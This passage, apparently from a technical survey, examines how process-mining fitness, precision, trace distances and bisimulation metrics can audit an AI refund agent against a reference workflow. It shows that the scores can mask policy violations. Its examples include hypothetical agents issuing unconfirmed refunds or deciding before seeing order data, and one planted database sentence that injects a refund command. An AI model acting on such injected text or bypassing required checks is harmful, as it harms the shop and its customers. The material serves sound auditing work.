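The cost function can penalize some steps more than others. Schwanen and van der Aalst mention "milestones", activities whose omission carries a very large penalty. Confirmation looks like a natural milestone for the refund agent, but a large penalty for skipping it doesn't have the effect one might expect.

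Suppose skipping c costs 2 instead of 1. The 40 unconfirmed refunds now cost 80, the total cost is 100, and log fitness falls to 0.985. Raising the cost of skipping c above 2 doesn't change the score further, but it changes the lowest-cost match for v-l-r from v-l-c-r to v-l-e, with an unexpected refund and a missing escalation at a cost of 1 each. The diagnosis for the same behavior is then that the agent should have passed the case to a human.

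To prevent this, the shop also has to raise the penalty for an unexpected refund. If that and a skipped confirmation both carry a penalty of 10, each unconfirmed refund adds 10 and the total is 420. But the worst-case total also rises, to 14,060, because it treats every refund in the log as unexpected, so fitness falls only to 0.970. A shop that considers unconfirmed refunds unacceptable would do better to count them separately than to adjust the penalties until the overall score looks alarming.

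*Rewarding Structural Conformance of Reasoning using Process Mining* (2025) also applies alignments to language models' reasoning, but reverses the usual roles. The Inductive Miner builds a process model from each trace of the language model's reasoning, and an alignment compares that model with a reference trace. Like other inferred models, the mined model may allow runs other than the one it came from, so an alignment with few deviations doesn't guarantee that the language model reasoned in the order the reference trace prescribes.

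### Precision and the flower model

Every log fits the flower model, which allows any step, in any order, any number of times. Drawn as a Petri net, it has one place in the middle with all the steps around it like petals. The refund log has a fitness of 1 on this model, and so would the log of an agent that paid every refund without checking anything. The single-state automaton that scored 1.000 on the tau2-bench runs was also a flower model. High fitness is therefore useful evidence only if the model rules out some behavior, and precision is meant to measure how much it rules out.

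The most common way to measure precision uses "escaping edges", which are steps that the model allows at some point but that never occur there in the log. *The Imprecisions of Precision Measures in Process Mining* (Tax, Lu and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with two runs, a-c and a-d, and a model that allows b, c or d after a. At the start, the model allows one step and the log contains it. After a, the model allows three steps and the log contains two, so b is an escaping edge. Precision is the number of steps seen in the log divided by the number the model allows, with each point weighted by how many times the runs visit it. Both points have two visits, so precision is (2×1 + 2×2)/(2×1 + 2×3) = 6/8 = 0.75.

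The same calculation for the refund log and the flower model, weighted by the 3,770 recorded steps, gives a precision of about 0.36. The flower model allows all five steps at every point, but the log usually contains only one to three of them.

The refund reference model has a precision of 1, even though 50 runs violate it. The method can't follow a forbidden run through the model, so analysts usually replace each one with the closest run the model allows before calculating precision. This turns the unconfirmed refunds and the swapped runs into v-l-c-r, which removes every violation. Analysts can instead use only the parts of the runs that replay can fit. *Concurrency-Aware Process Model Forecasting with Causal Nets* does this, and reports what share of the log was usable alongside the precision score.

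Fitness alone can be a poor measure of a model inferred from agent runs. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, the net that the Inductive Miner produced for SWE-agent had a fitness of 1.00 but a precision of 0.13. If an analyst used that net as a reference for new runs, nearly every run would conform. The highest precision of any net in the comparison was 0.80, for the telecom tasks of tau2-bench, which have the most constrained workflow of the twelve datasets.

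Low precision means something different if the reference model is a policy written in advance. It shows that some permitted paths never occurred, perhaps because no customer needed them. This breaks no rule, but the log then contains no evidence of how the agent behaves on those paths.

### Generalization

A model that only lists the observed traces, much like a prefix tree, scores 1 on both fitness and precision but rejects any other trace. Syring and colleagues define generalization as the probability that unseen cases will fit the model.

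One way to estimate it is to compare, for each state, the number of visits with the number of different next steps. In the refund log, the state after v-l has 990 visits and only three different next steps, so the next visit is unlikely to add a fourth. The state after l-v has one next step but only 10 visits, which are too few to judge whether another visit would add a new one.

An auditor of a deployed agent wants to know something very similar, which is how likely the next run is to conform. But this estimate is seriously flawed for that purpose because it can't place forbidden runs in the model's states. The analyst has to replace them with allowed runs first, and each replaced run then adds visits, so duplicating a log full of violations can raise the score, as Syring and colleagues point out. They use the word "probability" only informally, because nobody knows the real process and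 it may change. An AI agent's process may change whenever the provider updates the language model or the shop edits the instructions.

### What a good measure should satisfy

Given how much the scores depend on bookkeeping, researchers have tried to write down what any sensible measure must do. Tax and colleagues proposed five axioms for precision:

- The same log and model always give the same score.
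- If a model allows everything another model allows and more, and the log fits both, the more permissive model does not score higher.
- Any model that rules something out scores higher than the flower model.
- Two models that allow the same traces get the same score.
- Adding allowed runs to a log that fits does not lower the score.

None of the measures they examined satisfied all five. They applied one version of the escaping-edges measure to a log with the single trace a-b-c and two drawings of the flower model. The drawings allow the same traces but scored 0.33 and 0.52, because one contains silent transitions that create extra states. A stricter model, in which every run must start with a, scored 0.44, lower than one of the flower drawings even though the flower model allows every trace. Adding one long but permitted run to the earlier example lowered its precision from 0.75 to 0.71,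 because the run passed through many states with escaping edges.

Another measure estimates from the log which steps could not have happened at each point. It failed the first axiom. Its results varied slightly from run to run, and its average precision over 20 runs was higher for the more permissive of two models.

In 2018 van der Aalst extended this work to 21 propositions covering fitness, precision and generalization. Syring and colleagues tested existing measures against them. Token replay fails several of the fitness propositions because its score can depend on the path it takes through the net and on how the net is drawn. All three generalization measures they tested also fail several propositions. Alignment fitness violates only the proposition that adding forbidden runs to a log never raises the score, which is one of those Syring and colleagues mark as debatable.

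The refund agent shows why that proposition matters. A log with only the 10 swapped runs has an alignment fitness of 0.71. Adding the 40 unconfirmed refunds raises it to 0.81, because each is closer to the model than a swapped run. An agent's fitness can therefore improve from one month to the next even if the agent breaks the rules more often. Syring and colleagues note that the proposition assumes a run either fits or doesn't, whereas alignments measure how closely it fits, and they leave a better requirement for future work.

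The fitness and precision measures in *Monotone Precision and Recall Measures for Comparing Executions and Specifications* (2018) do satisfy the propositions Syring and colleagues tested them on. They use eigenvalues to compare the sizes of two sets of traces, which works even if both sets are infinite. Roughly, an eigenvalue here describes how fast the number of possible traces grows as they get longer.

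But the eigenvalue measure of fitness does not account for how often each trace occurs in the log. If the same four traces occurred, the refund agent would get the same score whether it skipped confirmation in 40 runs or in 400. Passing the propositions makes a measure usefully consistent, but an auditor who cares about the rate of violations still needs a measure that counts runs.

### Long runs and concurrent agents

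Some alignments take a lot of computation to find, and until recently nobody had systematically worked out which ones. Schwanen and van der Aalst study how hard it is to decide whether a trace can be aligned with the reference model without exceeding a given total penalty for deviations. The difficulty depends mainly on how much the model allows to happen in parallel.

Their results mostly concern workflow nets, which are Petri nets with one start place and one end place. A workflow net is sound if every run can finish properly and every step can occur in some run, and it is safe if no place ever holds more than one token. In a free-choice net, any two steps that compete for a token have the same input places. Process trees are simpler models, built by nesting sequences, choices, loops and parallel branches.

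| Reference model | Difficulty of finding an alignment within a given cost |
|---|---|
| Safe and sound workflow net | PSPACE-complete |
| Sound free-choice workflow net | NP-complete |
| Process tree | NP-complete |
| Process tree without parallel branches | polynomial time |
| Process tree in which each step name occurs once | polynomial time |
| Net with a fixed limit on the total number of tokens | polynomial time |

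A polynomial-time problem remains manageable as the input grows. No known method solves an NP-complete problem quickly on every input, and PSPACE-complete problems are believed to be even harder.

The reference model for a single agent that takes one step at a time can be an ordinary automaton, which is a net with one token. The search then has only one point for each combination of trace position and state. A run of 10,000 steps and a reference with 50 states give about 500,000 points, which a computer can search quickly. Long runs are therefore not a computational problem, though each deviation in them has less effect on the score.

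Concurrent agents are harder to check. Ten refund agents working at once, each in one of five states, have 5¹⁰ or almost 10 million joint states, and the search must combine these with every position in the log. The difficulty is greatest if the log doesn't record which agent took each step, because an entry c could belong to any agent waiting for a confirmation, and a wrong guess may not cause a mismatch until much later. Deciding whether a log could be an interleaving of several prescribed sequences is NP-complete, even if all the sequences are identical.

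Adding the agent's name to each step's label in the log removes much of this problem. Agent 1's confirmation and agent 2's then have different labels, so the ten parallel procedures form a process tree in which each label occurs only once. Schwanen and van der Aalst's results guarantee an alignment in polynomial time for such a tree. If the agents never wait for each other, the analyst can split the log by agent and align each part separately. Agents that exchange messages or wait for each other halfway through a task may need a reference model that is not a process tree, and the harder cases in the table can then apply again.

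These results describe the worst case, and real logs are often easier. *FoldA* (2025) tested a method for partial-order alignments, which don't force parallel steps into a single sequence. With a limit of 100 seconds per trace, it completed 328 of 500 traces from one artificial log and 697 of 1,000 from a large real one, while the ordinary A* search completed all of them. So representing concurrency more fully can take longer than the standard method, even on models that the standard method handles well.

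If an alignment takes too long to compute, token replay is a possible substitute. In the tests in *A Novel Token-Based Replay Technique to Speed Up Conformance Checking*, an improved version of replay was clearly faster on the largest logs. An analyst could replay every run first and compute alignments only for those with missing or remaining tokens.

### Finding the deviating step

For an auditor, the list of moves in the alignments is usually more useful than the fitness score. For the refund log, this list contains 40 model-only moves on c, all in runs that ended in a refund. Dividing these by the 810 refunds gives the 5 percent that the overall score hid. Some work on payment agents also scores individual transitions this way.

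The location of a deviation is sometimes ambiguous. For l-v-c-r, one alignment of cost 2 has an extra lookup at the start and a missing one later, and another has a missing identity check and an extra one later. Both describe the same swap, but a count of missing identity checks will include or exclude these 10 runs depending on which alignment the software returns. *Technical Report with Proofs for A Full Picture in Conformance Checking* (Bär et al., 2025) extends the A* search to find all the optimal alignments, in a standard form that avoids listing equivalent ones separately. An auditor could then treat a deviation as certain only if every optimal alignment contains it.

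Neither fitness nor escaping-edges precision shows whether the agent takes the permitted paths as often as it should. A refund agent that escalated all 1,000 cases would have a fitness of 1. Its precision would be 0.75, because the model allows a confirmation after the lookup that never appears in the log. A single proper refund would raise it to 1. Methods like those in *Stochastic Alignments* (2025) also account for the probabilities in the reference model.

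## Trace equivalence and distances between trace distributions

An alignment cost measures how far one run departs from the reference model. To compare whole systems, an analyst has to compare the sets of traces they can produce or, if frequencies matter, the probability of each trace under each system.

### Trace inclusion and trace equivalence

Trace inclusion, also called strict refinement, means that every trace of one system is also a trace of the other. Two systems are trace-equivalent if inclusion holds in both directions, so they can produce exactly the same traces.

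A safety specification forbids certain events, such as a refund without an earlier confirmation, and trace inclusion is enough to check it. If every trace of the agent is a trace of the reference, and no trace of the reference contains an unconfirmed refund, then the agent can't issue one. Trace equivalence would also require the agent to be capable of every permitted trace. An agent that settled every case itself would fail because it never escalated, even if it did nothing the specification forbids. *Decomposability in Input Output Conformance Testing* (2013) describes conformance testing as checking that the observable behavior is included in the prescribed behavior.

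An agent that stops after the lookup may still satisfy inclusion, because its trace is the beginning of a permitted one. Yet inclusion is too strict for a language model, which may give a tiny probability to almost any sequence of steps, including sequences the reference model forbids. Neither inclusion nor equivalence depends on when a system makes its choices, so two systems can have the same traces and still differ in what they can do next.

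### When users and tools supply the inputs

The refund agent doesn't control everything in its traces. Step c, for example, combines a question from the agent with an answer from the customer. Tretmans's theory of input-output conformance (ioco) separates the two. It marks inputs from outside the system with a question mark and outputs from the system with an exclamation mark, so step c becomes `ask!` followed by `yes?` or `no?`.

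After any trace σ, let out(σ) be the set of outputs that can come next. A system conforms to its specification if, for every trace σ that the specification allows,

out(σ) in the system ⊆ out(σ) in the specification.

According to *Talking quiescence* (2012), this means that the system never gives an unexpected output as long as it receives only inputs that the specification allows. If the customer answers no?, the agent has not deviated, but it does deviate if it then pays the refund anyway.

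Silence also counts as an output. Testers call a state quiescent if the system will produce nothing until it receives another input. *Compositionality, Decompositionality and Refinement in Input/Output Conformance Testing* (2016) explains that counting silence as an output rules out trivial systems that never produce any output. An agent that falls silent after yes? therefore fails, because the specification expects a refund then. A tester can recognize silence only by waiting, and Brandán Briones et al. (2025) model it with time-outs in *Time for Quiescence*.

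Ioco suits agents because it depends only on what they do. It also assumes that the system accepts any input the tester provides, at any time (*Quiescence in Concert*, 2026). A chat agent more or less satisfies this assumption, since a customer can type anything at any point and a tool can return anything, but much ordinary software doesn't.

The weakness of ioco is that it places no requirements on what happens after an input the specification doesn't mention. Suppose the order database returns a record containing the planted sentence "refund this customer immediately". If the specification has no such input, whatever the agent does next conforms. The shop can prevent this by giving every state a catch-all input, other?, that leaves the state and its permitted outputs unchanged. The specification then accepts all inputs, which makes ioco the same as trace inclusion, according to *Talking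 quiescence*.

Like refinement, ioco limits which outputs may occur, but not how often.

### Measuring the difference in probabilities

In *Earth Movers’ Stochastic Conformance Checking*, Leemans, Syring and van der Aalst use a small example to show why trace frequencies matter. A log contains a-b once and b-a 99 times, while the model gives a-b a probability of 0.99 and b-a a probability of 0.01. The two distributions overlap by only 2 percent, yet any measure that ignores the model's probabilities gives perfect fitness and precision. They also point out that one distribution can't contain another, because the probabilities in each add up to 1, so a single distance replaces separate scores for fitness and precision.

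The simplest such distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. For traces, it equals half the sum of the differences over all individual traces:

| Trace | Log | Reference | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| v-l-c-r | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| v-l-e | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| v-l-r | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 |
| l-v-c-r | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |

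The differences add up to 0.10, so the total variation distance is 0.05. It would still be 0.05 if the 50 forbidden runs had contained only refunds, because total variation treats any two different traces as equally far apart.

The earth mover's distance takes into account how similar traces are. It treats the two distributions as piles of earth and measures the least work needed to turn one into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. Leemans and colleagues define the distance between two traces as the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other, divided by the length of the longer trace. For example, v-l-r is 1/4 away from v-l-c-r and 1/3 away from v-l-e, while l-v-c-r is 1/2 away from v-l-c-r and 3/4 away from v-l-e.

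In the refund log, the cheapest plan moves all the swapped runs and 30 of the 40 unconfirmed refunds to v-l-c-r, and the other 10 unconfirmed refunds to v-l-e. The cost is

0.01 × 1/2 + 0.03 × 1/4 + 0.01 × 1/3 ≈ 0.016,

which corresponds to a conformance score of about 0.984. The plan is not a good diagnosis, because nothing distinguishes the 10 unconfirmed refunds it turns into escalations from the other 30. It needs them only to fill a shortage of escalations.

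A model with loops can have infinitely many traces, so Leemans and colleagues also propose a truncated version that uses only enough traces to cover a chosen share of the probability. If every pair of different traces counts as distance 1, the calculation is much simpler, and the result is 1 minus the total variation distance. Goulart Rocha, Leemans and van der Aalst, in *Stochastic Conformance Checking Based on Expected Subtrace Frequency*, find neither version satisfactory. Sampling enough traces is difficult if many steps can run in parallel, and the simple version penalizes near misses as heavily as complete mismatches. They instead compare the frequencies of short sequences of steps, which they can compute exactly for a large class of models. For the refund log, the total variation distance over pairs of consecutive steps, with markers for the start and end of a run, is about 0.018.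 But comparing short sequences can miss a rule that connects distant steps.

*Probabilistic Process Discovery with Stochastic Process Trees* (2025) also mentions a variant that counts only the traces that the two distributions share. An auditor should avoid this variant because it leaves out the forbidden traces. In the refund log, the shared traces, v-l-c-r and v-l-e, occur in the 4-to-1 ratio that the reference prescribes.

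### Traces with probability zero

The Kullback-Leibler divergence from the observed distribution p to the reference q is the sum of p(t) × log₂(p(t)/q(t)) over all traces t. The reference gives v-l-r a probability of zero, so that trace's term, 0.04 × log₂(0.04/0), is infinite, which makes the whole sum infinite. The divergence would also be infinite if the log contained a single unconfirmed refund in a million runs. From reference to log, the divergence is only 0.074 bits, because the forbidden traces then have a weight of zero.

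Giving every forbidden trace a small probability would make the first number finite, but the result would depend largely on the probability chosen. The term for v-l-r is 0.61 bits if its reference probability is one in a million, and 1.01 bits if it is one in a billion.

*An Entropic Relevance Measure for Stochastic Conformance Checking in Process Mining* (Polyvyanyy, Moffat and García-Bañuelos, 2020) avoids the infinity by measuring how many bits it takes to record the log with the help of the model. A trace to which the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so v-l-c-r takes 0.32 bits and v-l-e takes 2.32. A trace with probability zero is recorded step by step. With five possible steps and an end marker, each symbol takes log₂ 6 or about 2.58 bits, so v-l-r takes 10.3 bits and l-v-c-r takes 12.9. Entropic relevance is the average number of bits per trace, including those needed to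 indicate which of the two methods each trace uses. For the refund log, the permitted runs contribute 0.69 bits, the forbidden ones 0.54 and the indicators 0.29, for a total of 1.52 bits.

This is quick to compute. The largest log that Polyvyanyy and colleagues tested had 43,809 traces and almost a million events, and took 0.47 seconds on average. But in one of their logs, which had long traces that rarely repeated, the step-by-step costs dominated the result. Agent logs often have such traces, so run length could account for much of their score.

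Entropic relevance is also not a distance. Polyvyanyy and colleagues designed it to find the best model for a given log, whereas an auditor keeps the reference fixed and compares logs. The refund log and four other possible logs show the problem:

| Log of 1,000 runs | Total variation | Earth mover's | Kullback-Leibler, log to reference | Entropic relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 confirmed refunds, 200 escalations | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.72 |
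| The refund log, with 50 forbidden runs | 0.05 | 0.016 | infinite | 1.52 |
| 700 confirmed refunds, 300 escalations | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.92 |
| 1,000 confirmed refunds | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 escalations | 0.80 | 0.40 | 2.32 | 2.32 |

An agent that never escalates scores 0.32 bits, better than the 0.72 bits of an agent that follows the reference exactly, because the most likely trace takes the fewest bits to record.

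Total variation and the earth mover's distance have a different problem. Both place the log with 700 refunds and 300 escalations further from the reference than the log with 50 forbidden runs, even though every run in the first log is permitted. The extra escalations may only mean that more customers had complicated cases that month. *Stochastic Process Mining*, by Leemans, van der Aalst and colleagues, gives a similar example. The earth mover's distance was 0.125 when half the runs skipped a required step, but 0.245 when every run was permitted and took a branch that only 2 percent of cases take in the model. This ordering is reasonable for judging whether a model describes a process well, but an auditor needs to separate forbidden behavior from unusual behavior. The simplest way is to report the rate of forbidden runs next to the distance.

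*Stochastic Alignments* deals with individual runs. It matches an observed trace to a permitted path that is both close and likely, by minimizing

(log₁₀(d + 1))^α × (1 − log₁₀ p)^(1−α),

where d is the number of deviations, p is the probability of the path and the analyst chooses α between 0 and 1. A higher α gives more weight to closeness. For v-l-r, the path v-l-c-r is both the closest and the likeliest, so every α gives the same answer.

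In the paper's case study of travel permits, the two goals conflict. The closest permitted path to one irregular trace had three deviations but a probability of only 0.32 percent. With α at 0.5, the method chose a path with four deviations and a probability of 7.23 percent. Both alignments showed that two administration approvals were missing. The likelier path also put the end of the trip before the expense declaration, whereas in the trace the employee declared the expenses first. This difference in order may be useful to an auditor, but that depends on treating the usual order as the right one.

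A forbidden trace thus gets an explanation instead of an infinite score. But if a trace fits the model exactly, d is 0 and the formula gives 0, no matter how unlikely the path is. The 1,000 escalations would all align perfectly, so stochastic alignments can't replace a distance between distributions.

### What a small total variation distance guarantees

Total variation has an advantage that the other measures lack, which is a bound on every property of a trace at once. Let p and q be the two distributions, and let E be the set of traces that have some property, such as containing an unconfirmed refund. The proof takes two lines:

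1. Total variation is the largest value of |p(A) − q(A)| over all sets of traces A, and E is one of those sets.
2. So if the total variation distance is at most ε, then |p(E) − q(E)| ≤ ε.

Kiefer (2018) notes in *On Computing the Total Variation Distance of Hidden Markov Models* that if several models lie within ε of each other in total variation distance, an analyst can compute the probability of a property on one of them and know it for the rest to within ε.

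In the refund example, forbidden traces have probability 0 in the reference and 0.05 in the log, so the difference equals the bound. More generally, if forbidden traces have probability 0 in the reference, the rate of forbidden runs can't exceed the total variation distance. The auditor can use this bound without listing the forbidden traces in advance.

The bound is less helpful for rare and serious events. If the reference allows a harmful event once in 10,000 runs, a system at a distance of 0.05 could still produce that event in about 5 percent of runs. The bound also covers only properties that can be defined in terms of the named steps.

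A small earth mover's distance gives much weaker protection than a small total variation. Suppose a procedure has 100 steps and the agent skips the same one in every run. Each trace is 1/100 away from the correct one, so the earth mover's distance is only 0.01, although the probability of skipping that step has gone from 0 to 1. Two different traces of at most n steps are at least 1/n apart, so total variation is at most n times the earth mover's distance. To guarantee a total variation of at most 0.05 for runs of up to 100 steps, the earth mover's distance would have to be at most 0.0005.

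### Computing the distance between two models

The refund reference has two traces, so the sum is short. A labelled Markov chain, which emits a named step at each transition, may have infinitely many traces. Different states may also emit the same step, so the trace may not show which state the chain is in.

*On the Total Variation Distance of Labelled Markov Chains* (Chen and Kiefer, 2014) studies chains that run forever. It shows how to decide in polynomial time whether the total variation distance between two chains is exactly 0 or exactly 1. A distance of 0 means that the chains give every event the same probability, and a distance of 1 means that a single infinite run almost certainly reveals which chain produced it. Deciding whether the distance exceeds a given threshold is NP-hard, and the distance can be irrational even when all the transition probabilities are simple fractions. In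 one of the paper's examples it is √2/4. The distance can still be approximated as closely as desired, using one sequence of estimates that approaches it from below and another that approaches it from above.

Kiefer later proved that for chains whose runs end, no algorithm can decide in every case whether the distance is greater than a given threshold. Approximating the distance to a large number of binary digits is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to any NP problem.

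The undecidability rarely matters to an auditor, because it concerns distances that may lie arbitrarily close to the threshold, and few auditors need more than two decimal places. For chains without loops, Kiefer gives a simple sampling method. The analyst generates traces from each model and counts how often a trace has a higher probability under the other model. Estimating the distance to within 0.01 with 95 percent confidence takes about 88,000 traces per model. This requires little computation, but the analyst must be able to calculate each trace's probability under both models, which is possible for an inferred Markov chain but usually not for the agent itself.

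Kiefer points out that with loops, the traces that matter may be exponentially long, so the simple method may take exponential time. A limit on the number of steps per run, which many agents already have, removes this difficulty.

*Total Variation Distance for Product Distributions is #P-Complete* (2024) shows that the exact distance is hard to compute even if every position in the sequence is independent of the others. *On Deterministically Approximating Total Variation Distance* (2023) gives a way to approximate the distance without random sampling for chains in which each step identifies the next state. This applies to runs of limited length from a chain that remembers only the latest step, such as those produced by last-activity merging. The error is a fraction of the distance itself, which helps when the distance is small, because a fixed error of 0.01 would be of little use if the true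 distance were 0.002.

Banse, Abate and Jungers (2025), in *Comparing Labeled Markov Chains*, study a distance that gives less weight to later differences. It is the sum over all i of (m − 1)/mⁱ times the total variation distance between the two systems' first i steps, where m is the number of labels. Computing it exactly is #P-hard, and so is running their approximation scheme.

The weighting also suits the refund agent poorly. With five steps and an end marker, m is 6 and the distance is about 0.011. The 10 swapped runs contribute 0.010 of this because they differ from the reference at the first step. The 40 unconfirmed refunds contribute only 0.001 because they differ at the third step. In a long agent run, a forbidden payment near the end would add very little to the distance.

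### Why long traces are a problem

The true total variation distance tends to grow with the length of the runs. Suppose the reference repeatedly makes the same two-way choice with equal probabilities, while the agent picks the first option 51 percent of the time. The distance between them is about 0.08 over 100 choices and about 0.68 over 10,000. Chen and Kiefer describe the limiting case, in which two chains can both begin with any finite sequence of steps but have a distance of 1, because the difference in their frequencies almost certainly shows in the long run.

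Estimating the distance from a log adds a separate error. Suppose a procedure has 20 independent yes-or-no choices, each with equal probabilities, so it has 2²⁰, or about a million, possible traces. If an agent follows the reference exactly, nearly all of 1,000 runs will be different. Each observed trace has a frequency of about 1/1,000 in the log but a probability of about one in a million in the reference. The calculation used for the refund log would give a distance of 0.999, although the true distance is 0.

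Real agent logs show the same effect. The 2,000 SWE-agent runs took 1,730 different paths, so at least 1,460 paths occurred only once. If an analyst split that log into halves of 1,000 runs, the total variation distance between them would be at least 0.73, even though the same system produced both.

Using an inferred Markov chain instead of the raw frequencies avoids this, since the chain also assigns probabilities to traces that were never observed. But the result is then the distance from the reference to the chain, so it doesn't reflect any dependence on earlier steps that the chain leaves out.

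The probability of one event chosen in advance is much easier to estimate. With 40 unconfirmed refunds in 1,000 independent runs, the 95 percent margin of error is about 1.2 percentage points, regardless of the runs' length. The difference between two systems' probabilities of such an event is a lower bound on their total variation distance, so a fairly small log can show that the systems differ. Tests of whether two services run the same model also aim to detect such a difference. Showing that two systems are close takes much more data, because it requires an upper bound that covers every possible event.

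## Bisimulation and bisimulation distances

Bisimulation is stricter than trace equivalence because it compares the options each system has at every step, not only its finished runs. A bisimulation distance expresses this comparison as a number. Both require knowing which state a system is in, which is difficult to determine for a language-model agent.

### The matching game

Bisimulation can be described as a game between a challenger and a matcher, played on two systems that begin in their starting states. In each round, the challenger picks one of the systems and makes it take any available step. The matcher must then make the other system take a step with the same name. The challenger may switch systems between rounds. If the matcher can always answer, however long the game lasts, the systems are bisimilar.

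The formal definition, given for example in *On Generalized Performance Evaluation and Generalized Controller Synthesis* (2026), describes a winning strategy for the matcher as a set of pairs of states. Whenever one state in a pair can take a step, the other can take a step with the same name, and the two resulting states are also a pair in the set. A weaker version lets a system take silent internal steps before it matches a step, which suits agents whose reasoning isn't logged.

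Bisimilar systems always have the same traces, because the matcher can copy any run. But systems with the same traces are not always bisimilar.

### An agent that decides too early

In the refund reference, the choice between confirmation (c) and escalation (e) comes after the order lookup (l). Suppose the observed agent makes this choice before the lookup, with the same probabilities. Step l then leads to a state where only c can follow in 80 percent of runs, and to a state where only e can follow in the other 20 percent. Both systems produce v-l-c-r with probability 0.8 and v-l-e with probability 0.2, so the total variation distance between their trace distributions is 0.

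The challenger can still win the game. It makes the agent take v and then l, reaching the state that leads only to e, and the matcher answers with v and l in the reference. The challenger then switches to the reference and takes c. The agent can't take c from its state, so the matcher loses.

If the challenger could only choose the agent's moves, the matcher would win, because the reference can copy everything the agent does. This one-way relation is called simulation. It is enough to show that the agent does nothing forbidden, while the full game also shows that the agent has lost an option it should still have.

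Losing that option matters if the order data is supposed to decide the case. Suppose 20 percent of orders need a human's approval, and the agent makes its early choice at random, escalating 20 percent of the time. It then wrongly escalates 20 percent of the orders it should refund and wrongly refunds 80 percent of those it should escalate. Each mistake affects 16 percent of all orders, so the agent handles 32 percent wrongly, although its log looks perfect.

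If the log contains only the five letters, no number of runs will reveal the problem. An inferred model doesn't help either, because the prefix tree puts all runs that begin with v-l in one state, and merging states can't separate them again. *Kleene Algebra* (2025) proves that bisimilarity and trace equivalence coincide for deterministic automata, in which a state never has two outgoing steps with the same name. The prefix tree and the refund reference are both deterministic.

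The shop could solve this by logging the lookup's result as part of the step, for example as "l, refund allowed" or "l, approval needed". About a third of the early agent's runs would then contain a forbidden sequence, and an ordinary trace comparison would find them.

A tester could also save the conversation just before the order record arrives, rerun the agent from there with different records, and see whether its decision changes. This is much easier with a language model than with a human clerk, because the model's memory of the case is the text in its context. If the model has decided before it sees the record, the decision must come from something in that text, such as a line of reasoning or the customer's tone.

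### From a relation to a distance

For probabilistic systems, Larsen and Skou defined two states as bisimilar if they have the same label and the same probability of moving into each group of bisimilar states. In the refund example, each state can be labeled with the latest step. After l, the reference moves to c with probability 0.8, while the early agent does so with probability 1 or 0, so the states after l are not bisimilar. Neither are the states after v.

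A yes-or-no answer is too crude for most purposes. Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Probabilistic Bisimilarity for Labelled Markov Chains*, trace the idea of measuring the difference to Giacalone and colleagues, and the distance most used today to Desharnais and colleagues. Van Breugel and Worrell later showed that an equation can define it. With a discount factor γ added, the equation is

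d(s, t) = 1 if s and t have different labels, and otherwise

d(s, t) = γ × the minimum over all couplings ω of Σ ω(u, v) × d(u, v).

A coupling pairs the possible next states of s with those of t, and ω(u, v) is the probability it gives to the pair u and v. For each next state of s, the probabilities of its pairs must sum to the probability of moving there from s, and likewise for t. The minimum over all couplings is called the Kantorovich distance. It is the earth mover's distance from the previous section, applied to next states instead of whole traces, with d itself as the distance between states.

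Because d appears on both sides, the equation is a fixed-point definition, and the bisimulation distance is its smallest solution. An analyst can find it by setting every distance to 0 and applying the equation repeatedly. With γ = 0.9, the refund example takes three rounds:

1. States with different labels get distance 1, and all other pairs stay at 0.
2. After l, the reference is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 away from the agent's state that leads only to c, and 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 away from the one that leads only to e.
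3. After v, the distance is 0.9 × (0.8 × 0.18 + 0.2 × 0.72) = 0.81 × 0.32, or about 0.26.

Without the discount, the distance would be 0.32, the same as the share of cases that the early agent handles wrongly. The match follows from the meaning of the undiscounted distance, which *On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance* (Fatmi, Kiefer et al., 2026) describes as the probability that two systems, run side by side and paired as well as possible, ever reach states with different labels. The pairing has to proceed one step at a time, so it can't use the agent's early choice to determine the reference's later one.

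Total variation allows any pairing of complete runs, including pairings that look ahead. It is therefore never larger than the undiscounted bisimulation distance. This table gives both distances from the starting state:

| Agent compared with the refund reference | Total variation | Bisimulation, no discount | Bisimulation, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decides before the lookup, with the same odds | 0 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
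| Behaves as in the refund log | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Escalates every case | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.58 |

### What a small distance guarantees

Since the undiscounted distance is at least as large as total variation, it gives the same guarantee for every property of a trace.

Fatmi and colleagues note that the distance also bounds the difference in every formula of a logic that can express questions about probabilities partway through a run. One such question is how much the lookup request changes the chance of escalation before the record arrives. In the reference, the chance is 20 percent both before and after the request. In the early agent, it rises to 100 percent in a fifth of runs and drops to 0 in the rest, an average change of 32 percentage points.

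In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from numerical rewards, researchers use a similar distance. It applies to Markov decision processes, in which an agent's actions affect both its reward and the next state. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2004), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, replaced the comparison of labels with a difference in rewards. In its usual form, the definition is

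d(s, t) = max over actions a of ( |r(s, a) − r(t, a)| + γ × K(s, t, a) ),

where r is the reward and K is the Kantorovich distance between the next states after action a. The best total reward obtainable from s, with later rewards discounted, then differs from that obtainable from t by at most d(s, t).

The maximum over actions is a drawback for conformance checking. Two states could be far apart only because of what would happen if the agent deleted the customer's account, even if it never does. Castro's 2020 policy-dependent version avoids this by averaging rewards and transitions over the actions that a given policy takes. The guarantee then applies to the policy's expected reward, not to the best possible reward.

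These definitions compare states within one process, but an auditor has to compare two processes. *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* (Tao, Xu and You, 2025) defines a distance between a state of one process and a state of another, and proves that it is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality. The distance from the real agent to the reference is therefore at most the distance from the agent to its inferred model plus the distance from that model to the reference. The auditor can compute the second term exactly but has to estimate the first, which is the error in the inferred model.

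Tao and colleagues also bound the distance between two processes with the same states, using the total variation between their transition probabilities. Suppose both processes have the same rewards, which differ by at most 1 between any two states, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. If the total variation is 0.01 at every step, the bound is 0.9, on a scale from 0 to 10. Small errors at each step can therefore add up to a noticeable distance.

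The usefulness of a guarantee about rewards depends on which rewards are chosen. If the rewards depend only on the named steps, the early agent earns the same average reward as the reference, because their traces have the same probabilities. The reward would have to depend on the order record to reflect the harm the early agent does.

### Small errors in the probabilities

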